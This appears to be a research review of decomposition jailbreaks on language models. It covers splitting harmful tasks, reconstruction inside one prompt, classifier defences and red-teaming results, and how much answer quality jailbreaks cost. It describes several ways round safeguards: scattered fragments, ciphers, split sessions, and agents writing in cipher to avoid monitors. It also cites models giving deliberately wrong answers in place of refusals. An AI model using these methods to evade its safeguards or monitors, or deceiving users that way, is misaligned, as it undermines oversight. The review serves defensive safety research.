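# Who reassembles a split harmful task: the AI model or the human attacker

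## What it means to split a task and join the answers

A decomposition attack uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a harmful task that the model would refuse if asked outright. The attacker splits the task into parts that each look acceptable, collects answers to the parts, and joins the answers into a usable whole. The joiner may be the model itself, a second and weaker model, a program, or a person with several sets of notes, and these differ a great deal in skill.

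Such attacks already occur outside laboratories. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI threat report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants had a model draft cover letters and answer interview questions, all ordinary requests, and assembled the fraud themselves. The paper also cites the man who set off a vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT separate factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show that he separated his questions to avoid a refusal, and a search engine would probably have answered the one about Arizona law just as well.

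Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, using people's ratings of sample answers or attacks that the developers write themselves. They also add classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this layering as defence in depth, in which every layer has holes that the next layer may cover. A guarded model is a capable model with such protections, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to give an answer it would otherwise refuse.

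Standard filters check one conversation at a time, and attackers exploit this by splitting a task across several. The alternative is stateful monitoring, which evaluates each request together with earlier ones. It works only to the extent that the provider can link requests to the same user.

### The three jobs

Every decomposition attack has three steps. In Brown and colleagues' notation, a decomposer splits the task X into parts X₁ to Xₙ, the guarded model answers each part to produce Y₁ to Yₙ, and a composer reasons from those answers to a final result Y. In their experiments, a small model without safeguards acts as both decomposer and composer, but a person could fill either role.

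Whoever splits a harmful task needs some idea of what it consists of, because each part has to look innocent on its own and the parts together have to cover the whole task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had people divide some tasks by hand. For tasks they found hard for people to divide, they had a weak model propose related harmless questions instead.

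When an attacker sends the parts of a task separately, no jailbreak is needed, because the guarded model is doing ordinary work and has nothing to refuse. Jones and colleagues observe that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent steps with easy but harmful ones. The attacker can give the difficult steps to a strong model and the rest to a weak one. A frontier model can therefore contribute to harm without ever producing a harmful output, and better refusal training on that model does not remove the problem.

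Not every list of smaller questions amounts to a real split. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a set of 253 test tasks for software agents (programs in which a language model carries out steps with tools such as databases and file stores) and set four conditions for it:

- The whole task is harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on one another.
- Each step is harmless by itself, and all of them together complete the task.
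- A weak model without safeguards could not do the whole task alone.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If an unguarded model can already do the job, the attacker has no reason to split it, and a test that uses such a task measures a method the attacker doesn't need.

Combining the answers gets less attention than the other two jobs, perhaps because it isn't visible in an automated test. The combiner has to put the answers in order, check that they rest on the same assumptions, notice what is missing, and decide whether the result is right. How much of this the attacker has to do depends on the route.

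### Four combiners

The guarded model can join the pieces itself. In single-prompt reconstruction, it receives all the fragments in one conversation, rebuilds the request and answers it. This is a jailbreak in the full sense, because the model gives an answer that its training should have prevented.

The attacker can also run a helper model to join the answers. This is a model without safeguards, usually weaker than the guarded model, that can also split the task. Helper models are easy to get because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The International AI Safety Report (2026) puts the best of these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A helper model can therefore still be capable, and its strength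 changes from one release to the next.

A software agent joins the parts differently, because each step changes something in a shared system, such as a file or a database entry. These changes combine even if no single text contains the whole plan.

The remaining combiner is a person. In multi-session splitting, the attacker sends the parts in separate conversations, and the answers are joined outside the service, where the provider cannot see it happen. A helper model can also join them, but in the simplest form of the attack a person does it.

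| Who splits | Who combines | What reaches the attacker at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, or a script the attacker runs | The guarded model, in one conversation | One complete answer |
| The helper model, or the attacker | The helper model | One complete answer, which the weaker model wrote from the stronger model's partial answers |
| The attacker, or a model that plans the steps | A software agent, through its actions in shared systems | A changed system or a finished product |
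| The attacker | The attacker, or another person | Separate answers that someone still has to fit together |

A real attack can fit more than one of these rows. A person may split a task by hand and have a helper model join the answers, or take over from an agent that gets stuck.

### A sauce recipe, asked for in two ways

A restaurant runs a cooking assistant on a guarded model. The assistant answers general kitchen questions but refuses to give the recipe for the house sauce. A customer wants to make the sauce at home.

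In the single-prompt version, the customer sends one message that contains the request in fragments. The model puts the fragments together, works out what the customer is asking for, and answers with a complete recipe for 2 litres of sauce: the quantities of tomato, onion, vinegar, sugar and salt, the order of the steps, a simmering time of 20 minutes, and a note on how thick the finished sauce should look. The recipe may be wrong, but its quantities and time refer to the same batch because one answer covers both, and the customer only has to follow it.

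In the other version, the customer opens two separate sessions. One gives quantities for 2 litres of this sort of sauce. The other gives a heating time of 50 minutes, based on a 5-litre batch. Both answers are correct, but when the customer copies them onto the same sheet, the heating time doesn't match the quantities.

The sauce has to lose a fifth of its volume as it simmers. Suppose the customer's stove boils off 1 litre of water in 50 minutes. A 5-litre batch has to lose 1 litre, so it needs 50 minutes. A 2-litre batch has to lose only 0.4 litres, which takes 20 minutes. If the customer simmers the smaller batch for 50 minutes, it loses 1 litre, leaving 1 litre of paste instead of 1.6 litres of sauce, with the salt 1.6 times as concentrated as it should be.

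A cook who knows why sauces simmer can fix this mismatch in half a minute. Someone who does not know may not notice it, since neither answer contains an error and they conflict only when combined. Neither session covered when to add the vinegar, either, because the customer did not know that it mattered and so did not ask. Getting past the refusal was the easy part of this route, and the rest depended on the customer's own cooking knowledge.

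If a helper model joins the notes instead of the customer, the result depends on whether it notices the difference between 2 and 5 litres. If it doesn't, it may write a tidy recipe with the wrong time in it, which is arguably worse than two loose notes because it looks finished. An agent that controlled the restaurant's ordering system and stove would give the customer a pot of sauce, good or burnt, and no recipe to read.

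### Success rate and uplift

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, which is the share of attempts that a test's rule counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whatever applies this rule the judge, which may be a person, a search for certain words, or another model. A judge can be perfectly precise and still measure nothing of interest, as in their example of a rule that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus".

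Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much two judges of an attack's success can disagree. They ran eight known attacks on three small open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests, which makes 150 cases for each attack. One attack translates the request into a less common language. It succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases (96.0%) under a rule that counts any response without stock refusal phrases as a success, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a larger model graded how specific and convincing each response was. The disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, as the paper points out, and nobody had checked the second judge against human labels in this setting. But the researchers also read the 50 final responses from one of the models, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

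Many tests count a request as a success if any one of several attempts gets through, so the number of attempts matters too. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90. In the test, a judge picks out the response that worked. An attacker without a judge must recognise it among up to 90 responses, which takes some of the knowledge the attacker hoped to get from the model.

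Uplift is how much the guarded model raises an attacker's chance of completing a task above what the best alternative would give. The word needs a fixed meaning because organisations use it inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one version of a model to the next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the sense that matters for misuse. It compares a determined user who has the model with the same user equipped only with open documents, search engines and ordinary software. Brown and colleagues compare against a weak unguarded model instead. The best alternative is whichever of these two baselines would help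 the attacker more.

A high success rate can come with little uplift even when the judge is sound, because the task may be easy. Brown and colleagues tried weak models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and most of the models scored above 80% with only a simple jailbreak. An attacker who gets a guarded model to answer those questions succeeds by the test's rule but gains almost nothing. Jones and colleagues note an extreme case in which a person who can already produce the harmful output has any model copy it, and the model counts as producing it without having helped at all.

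An answer may also be too vague to use. The UK AI Security Institute ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 language models on fraud tasks and rated 88.5% of the responses low on actionability. Most of them either declined or were too general to pose more risk than a basic internet search. Even a good answer does not complete the task, and Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful outputs, tends to stop as soon as harmful content appears. It does not show whether anyone could use the content, and it rarely includes a comparison with people who had only conventional tools.

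Suppose 100 customers each get the complete sauce recipe, so the attack success rate is 100%. If 70 of them would have made an equally good sauce from a cookbook, and 72 make one with the recipe, the model has helped 2 of the 100.

The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. In multi-session splitting, the guarded model may never give an answer it should have refused, so a test for forbidden content in its responses finds none. An attacker who knows how to combine the answers can still complete the harmful task, and the uplift is real if published sources would not have been enough.

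Success rates and refusal counts therefore don't measure how much an attacker still has to know, which depends on who combines the answers. For each of the four routes, the question is which of these skills the attacker still needs: knowing how to divide the task, seeing that two correct answers do not fit together, recognising a wrong result, and carrying out by hand what the finished text describes.

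## When the model rebuilds the request inside one prompt

In single-prompt reconstruction, the attacker scatters fragments of a forbidden request through a longer, mostly harmless text, and the guarded model has to find them before it can rebuild and answer the request. *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to propose that the model under attack can rebuild the question itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later found that its own filters were vulnerable to such attacks, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction attacks.

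Here the attacker splits up a question and the model puts it back together, whereas on the other routes the attacker divides the work itself. Splitting the question takes no knowledge of how to do the work. The attacker only has to know that the thing they are asking for exists.

### Why this route exposes the attack

The whole request passes through a single conversation, so the provider's systems hold every fragment, the answer, and often a rebuilt version of the question. Whether a filter catches the attack depends on how much of this it checks at once.

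*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's older design, which used two classifiers. One checked the prompt. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway, but did not have the prompt. A request scattered across the prompt could get past the first classifier because each segment looked harmless. The second should then have caught the answer, but some attackers also had the model disguise what it wrote, sometimes so heavily that the text made sense only when read with the prompt.

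The restaurant would have a similar problem, even if the request weren't disguised, if its filter checked only answers. A cooking assistant is supposed to write things like a recipe for 2 litres of tomato sauce, and only the prompt shows that this recipe is for the house sauce.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches as the model produces it, each time together with the conversation so far. They found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond. The model tended to reassemble the fragments in ways that resembled ciphers, which the prompt classifier had already learned to block. They therefore ran the existing prompt classifier on the answer as well, without training a new one.

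So when the attacker leaves the model to join the pieces, the filter may be able to examine the joined request. But the model can also answer the request without first writing it out in full.

Anthropic's later system partly covers that case. It adds a linear probe, a very small classifier whose input is the numbers the guarded model computes internally while processing text. A model has to recover the request in some form before answering it, so the probe may detect the request even where the visible text reveals little. In its January 2026 summary of the work, Anthropic argued that attackers find these internal numbers much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. That is plausible, but the company tested the probe on jailbreaks in general and published no separate result for reconstruction.

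### Finding a prompt and copying one

Joining the parts takes no subject knowledge, but somebody still has to find a prompt that works, and that takes skill with language models. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that treats these two kinds of expertise separately. The score for the subject, "capability gain", measures how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools and whether it helps experts or only novices. The score for skill with language models, "ease of weaponization", measures how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.

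The draft also distinguishes using a technique from obtaining it. Its "discoverability" score is highest for a technique that is already public, and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The draft covers only cybersecurity, but the same distinction applies to a reconstruction prompt on any subject. The person who finds the prompt may need weeks of practice with a particular model's filters, but others can then use a copy without that practice.

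A copied prompt is more useful the more questions it works for. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. Whoever has one effectively has the model without safeguards, at least for that domain. A prompt that works for only one question is much less useful for a long process, because the attacker would need a new prompt for each of the other questions.

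Organisations count universal jailbreaks differently, so their totals are hard to compare. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In its tests, described next, Anthropic counted partial successes separately from attacks that worked on every question.

### What it cost to find one

Anthropic offered outside red-teamers maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Participants had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a grading rubric for each question, listing the details that an answer from a model without safeguards would contain. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as that model's answer.

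Under this rule, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. A universal jailbreak, in the counts below, is an attack that succeeded on all eight.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four universal jailbreaks |
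| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 30 hours for the one high-risk vulnerability |

The first two rows are the most relevant comparison here because the main change between them was that the classifier checked the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the exchange classifier did not do better by refusing more. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half, and the one universal jailbreak took nearly four times as long to find as the earlier ones had on average.

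These numbers are small, though. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the 15 vulnerabilities were split at random in proportion to queries, it would have 3.7 on average, and two or fewer about 25% of the time. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack. The vulnerability counts fit the explanation that reading both sides helps, but they can't establish it alone.

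The exchange classifier also used a larger language model to check answers than the older pair did, which may account for some of the gain. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this difference affects the comparison much, since earlier work had found that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. Their counts cover every kind of jailbreak that participants tried, with no separate figure for reconstruction, so they measure how hard it was to find a working prompt in general.

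The hours in the table are self-reported and cover only the attacks that worked. For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues estimated from usage logs that all participants together spent 1,736 hours, compared with 30 hours for the one successful attack. An attacker starting from nothing cannot know in advance which 30 hours of work will succeed, so the total is probably a better guide to the effort needed to find a new prompt. The same logs work out to about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that many participants sent their prompts by script. If so, the work took programming skill as well as patience.

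The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair, so Anthropic looked for an arrangement that needed less. In the resulting two-stage system, a small exchange classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for this version, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on the participants' skill and the time they spend.

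In the production system, the probe screens every conversation first and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of the four systems, but that rate is based on a single event. By the same calculation as before, a system no stronger than the older pair would do this well about 15% of the time.

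Anthropic also changed the test between the second and third rows. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have helped the red-teamers, so they probably don't explain why the later systems held up well. They do make comparisons across the table inexact. The paper was written entirely by Anthropic employees, who were reporting on their employer's defences.

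Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, and in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. It did well because it refused far more requests than later versions. That is less encouraging, since a strong filter is easier to build when it can block more requests than ordinary customers would tolerate.

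### How far the price varies

Other models are much cheaper to break. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated random search that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Without human steering, the search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost by this method above $14,200.

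FAR.AI's search only recombined jailbreak techniques that other people had discovered and published, so an attacker needs hardly any jailbreak expertise to break the two weaker models. Known techniques were not enough against the two stronger models. This doesn't show that nobody could break them, but an attacker would have to find something new or spend more.

The UK AI Security Institute, using its own experts, got different results with earlier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, even though the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released only six months apart.

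In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any provider at present. The company aimed to make jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and it relied on monitoring to detect and shut down the ones that worked.

Monitoring limits how long a copy stays useful. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Within about three weeks of the model's release, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and did not describe it as a reconstruction attack, but a provider can respond to a reconstruction prompt in the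 same way once it has seen one.

If someone who finds a good prompt publishes it, thousands of people can use it, but the provider can read it too. If they share it with only a few people, it may work for longer, but most attackers still have to find their own. It is harder to say how quickly a provider notices a prompt that circulates privately. The Amazon case doesn't help answer this because the provider had a report to work from.

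### What is left for the attacker

Someone with a copied prompt and no subject knowledge now has a complete answer, but they still have to decide whether it is right. Sharma and colleagues argue that serious uplift requires non-experts to get accurate information reliably, because they usually can't check scientific claims themselves.

The red-teaming rule does not test for this. It gives points for expected details, and an answer counts as a success if it scores at least half of what an unguarded model scores. Suppose a rubric for the sauce lists ten details: the five quantities, the order of the steps, when to add the vinegar, the heat, the simmering time and the final thickness. An unguarded model gets all ten. An answer with five correct quantities and a wrong simmering time gets five points, because the wrong time loses no points, so it counts as a success. A cook could fill in the rest,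 but someone who has never made a sauce would have the right quantities and still burn it.

A single answer avoids the mismatch in batch sizes, but it can be consistent and still wrong. The model may have reconstructed a slightly different question from the one the attacker meant and answered that one well. Jailbreaks also tend to lower the quality of answers, by amounts that vary between attacks. An answer with either problem may still read as fluently as a correct one.

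An attacker who makes repeated attempts again has to recognise which response worked. Anthropic's draft scale assigns a lower capability gain when only some of a technique's outputs work, because the attacker "still has to supply the expert judgment the output was supposed to replace". Red-teamers on the later systems could check their answers against sample rubrics, which an attacker would not have.

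Long processes make the attacker's job harder again. Sharma and colleagues expect them to take many separate queries, which is why they worry about universal jailbreaks in particular. The attacker has to know what to ask next and notice when a later answer contradicts an earlier one. Keeping everything in one conversation helps, since the model can work from its earlier answers, but each further exchange also gives the classifier more text to check.

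Someone then has to do what the answer describes. A customer who only wanted a recipe to print in a cookbook has almost nothing left to do, but one who wanted dinner still has to cook it and judge when the sauce is thick enough, on a burner that may run hotter than the recipe assumes.

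## What answer quality is lost when the model does the joining

When a guarded model receives a request in fragments, it has to recover the question as well as answer it, and the extra work can make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this kind of loss its name. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

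jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, 32.3% under one attack, and 49% under the other. These are relative drops of 56% and 34%.

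These percentages probably understate the loss. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right, and the model under the worse attack scored only 7 points above that. The two attacks removed 85% and 51% of the model's accuracy above guessing.

Both attacks also made the model disguise its answer, so the figures don't show how much of the loss came from joining the fragments. Cunningham and colleagues were more concerned about the difference between the two attacks. If one reduces answer quality much less than the other, attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

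### Why researchers use harmless questions

Grading the answer to a harmful question takes an expert. Measuring how much quality was lost also requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse, for comparison, and outsiders rarely have one.

Earlier researchers relied on people's ratings instead. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five people rate 1,361 responses to a range of jailbreaks and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases ranked the jailbreaks partly in reverse of the human order (a rank correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a complete reversal). According to Souly and colleagues, the mismatch arose because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

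Nikolić and colleagues avoided the need for ratings by choosing biology and mathematics questions with known answers and then making models refuse them. They used three methods:

- They told the model in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, not to answer questions on the topic.
- They trained the model further on examples of refusals.
- They reworded school maths problems to mention harmful things, so that a model's existing safety training made it refuse a sum about bombs that it would have done for apples.

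Rewording a problem might in itself make it harder. To control for this, the researchers wrote a matching version of each problem about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if the model solved that version.

They then ran eight attacks, none of which splits the request, on three sizes of Llama 3.1 (open-weight models from Meta) and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was lowest for attacks such as showing the model many examples of compliance, and highest for one in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers. The middle-sized Llama normally solves 93.9% of the grade-school problems. A 91% tax, which the rewriting attack produced in one test, would reduce that to about 8%.

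An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, yet attacks on that model reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. In one example, the correct difference between two workers' earnings in cargo was 20 kilograms. The jailbroken model explained its working in detail, but it split the shipments in a way the problem didn't call for and answered 7.

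Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. This suggested that attackers could not reduce the loss in answer quality by choosing a more capable model, which would make the loss a lasting protection.

### Stronger Claude models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with newer models. The researchers, all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed systems before, including participants in Anthropic's reward programme and government red-teamers in Britain and the United States.

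Zhu and colleagues used five multiple-choice benchmarks covering graduate-level science, weapons-related biology, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, reasoning that a determined attacker would also look for the best one. An attacker with no answer key would find that harder, but could practise on harmless questions.

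The table gives the results on GPQA Diamond and the average over all five benchmarks. The losses are calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues published. Opus 4.6 appears twice because they also ran it at maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason at length before it answers.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average of the jailbreaks | Relative loss on GPQA Diamond | Mean relative loss, five benchmarks |
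|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% | 7.7% |

Most of the 7.7% average loss in the last row comes from one benchmark, the cloning questions. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 97.0% on them normally and 73.2% when jailbroken, a relative loss of about 25%. Its losses on the other four benchmarks average 3.5%. Longer thinking raised its normal score on the cloning questions by 21 points but its jailbroken score by only about 10, so the loss grew even though the jailbroken answers improved.

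The tax therefore doesn't measure uplift, which depends on how the jailbroken answers compare with the attacker's best alternative. Under an average jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 answered 55.1% of the weapons-related biology questions correctly. Nikolić and colleagues gave 1,000 questions from the same collection to the smallest Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, and it got 69.5% right with no jailbreak. The two teams asked the questions differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, an attacker with Haiku 4.5 and an average jailbreak would probably have done better with the free model.

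The comparison reverses for the strongest model. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 87.8% on those questions, compared with 82.8% for the largest Llama 3.1 without a jailbreak. It also beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

### Failing to recover the question

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks are ciphers, which encode the request so that the model has to decode it. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond and found that decoding the question successfully was strongly correlated with answering it correctly (0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

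Much of the weaker model's loss therefore occurs before it starts on the science, because it can't use its knowledge of the subject if it can't recover the question. Consistent with this, each model loses little on the jailbreaks it can decode and a great deal on the rest, and stronger models can decode more of them.

The best prompt also differed by model. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode everything before answering, while Haiku 4.5 did so when asked to answer straight away, apparently because it couldn't make use of the extra steps.

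The real loss for a weak model could be higher than 33%. In the two-message versions of the test, the second message listed the answer options in plain text, so a model that had decoded the question wrongly could still choose a sensible option. An attacker who asks an open question gives the model no such list.

Decoding may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models. In their most damaging attacks, another language model rewrote the prompt. If the rewriting lost or blurred part of the question, no target model could restore it, however capable. A cipher keeps the whole question in the prompt, so a sufficiently capable model can recover it. Loss in rewriting can only be part of the explanation, though, because in some tests they told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged.

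The same is true of a request split into fragments, since it still contains all the pieces. If this explanation is right, the loss in answer quality from reconstruction should also shrink as models improve.

### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks lowered even strong models' accuracy more on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by how much reasoning they need, measured by how much accuracy rose when a model could reason before answering. The rise was about 1 percentage point for the weapons-related biology questions, which mostly test recall, and 25 points for GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 12.0% on the biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

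Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues had found no clear rise in the tax between grade-school problems and the hardest competition mathematics, but they tested this on only one Llama model.

One possible reason is that disguising a conversation makes it harder for the model to reason. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), who found that models that could translate a cipher accurately still reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it. This would also apply to the two fragmenting attacks on Claude Opus 4, because both made the model disguise what it wrote.

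The model also lost more accuracy the more a jailbreak lengthened the prompt, while how unusual the text looked made no measurable difference. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the model to reconstruct a split task, because the text around the fragments makes the prompt longer.

Losses were even larger in a preliminary test with a software agent, which had to search for information, hand work to other agents and write up a result. Zhu and colleagues used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training and tested each of nine jailbreaks on 30 biology tasks. The average loss was 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on single questions. Losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak.

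The 40% figure has two caveats. When the researchers just enciphered the opening instruction, the agent decoded it once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read. So they told it to keep everything in cipher, but it did this for only 27.5% to 76.5% of its messages on average, depending on the cipher, and a monitor would have caught the rest. The researchers also tried only one of the many ways to adapt a jailbreak to an agent, so a more skilled attacker might lose less.

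By contrast, an older result shows almost no loss. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, compared jailbroken agents with agents doing harmless versions of similar tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless ones. The jailbreak was a single fixed template that didn't require the agent to work in cipher. Needing to stay hidden throughout a long task may explain some of the difference between this result and the newer ones, but not all of it, because jailbreaks without ciphers also lowered Opus 4.6's performance by at least 10%.

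### How much of this applies to reconstruction

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much answer quality a model loses from joining fragments alone. Judging by Zhu and colleagues' short descriptions, only three or four of their 28 jailbreaks scatter or break up the request, and all of those also use a cipher. One of them is among the four jailbreaks that Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 could not, which is about the closest there is to direct evidence that stronger models are better at joining.

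The fragmenting attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond by 34% and 56%. These losses are large compared with the later results, in which the average jailbreak lowered the score of Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, by 27%. Some of the difference probably comes from the method, since Zhu and colleagues kept the best of ten ways of asking. Even so, the averages in the table are not safe estimates of the loss from reconstruction.

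In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, Zhu and colleagues found that the latest version of Anthropic's classifier also blocked nearly every attempt for most of the 28 jailbreaks. A few complicated ciphers got through 52–92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

The tax gives defenders less protection because attackers can also get past the filter without accepting much worse answers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in 2026, searches for text that misleads the classifier and leaves the question itself unchanged. It got past the filter with 92–100% of the prompts on three protected models, which lost less than 5% of their accuracy. An attacker with the resources to run such a search has little reason to accept the losses that fragments cause, but someone who only has a copied reconstruction prompt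 doesn't have that choice.

Zhu and colleagues assume that a model loses about as much quality on a harmful question as on a harmless one, but a model might respond differently when it recognises the harm. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 responses from earlier experiments in which models could have refused a harmful request but instead gave a deliberately wrong answer that looked helpful. A test on harmless science questions wouldn't reveal this behaviour, so the loss of quality in real misuse may be greater than the benchmarks suggest.

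All five models in the newer study are Claude models. Zhu and colleagues expect other model families to follow the same trend, but nobody has confirmed it. Their finding is somewhat more credible because their employer would benefit if jailbreaks ruined answers, yet they advise developers not to rely on that effect when arguing that a model is safe.

Published measurements of how much jailbreaks reduce answer quality seem to stop at Opus 4.6, although stronger models have come out since. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, but that finding doesn't show how good the model's answers would be under a less severe jailbreak. If the trend has continued, newer models lose less quality on single questions. Their losses on long tasks are harder to predict, since there was already little evidence for those.

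### What a wrong answer means for a novice

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) classifies responses to jailbreaks as rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. A novice can usually recognise a refusal or an irrelevant answer, and often an answer too vague to act on, but an incorrect answer can look exactly like a successful one.

Published results often count flawed answers as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues sampled responses that four public benchmarks had counted as successes, split each into steps, checked every step by web search, and then checked whether the steps came in a workable order. On three of the four benchmarks, between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled responses failed.

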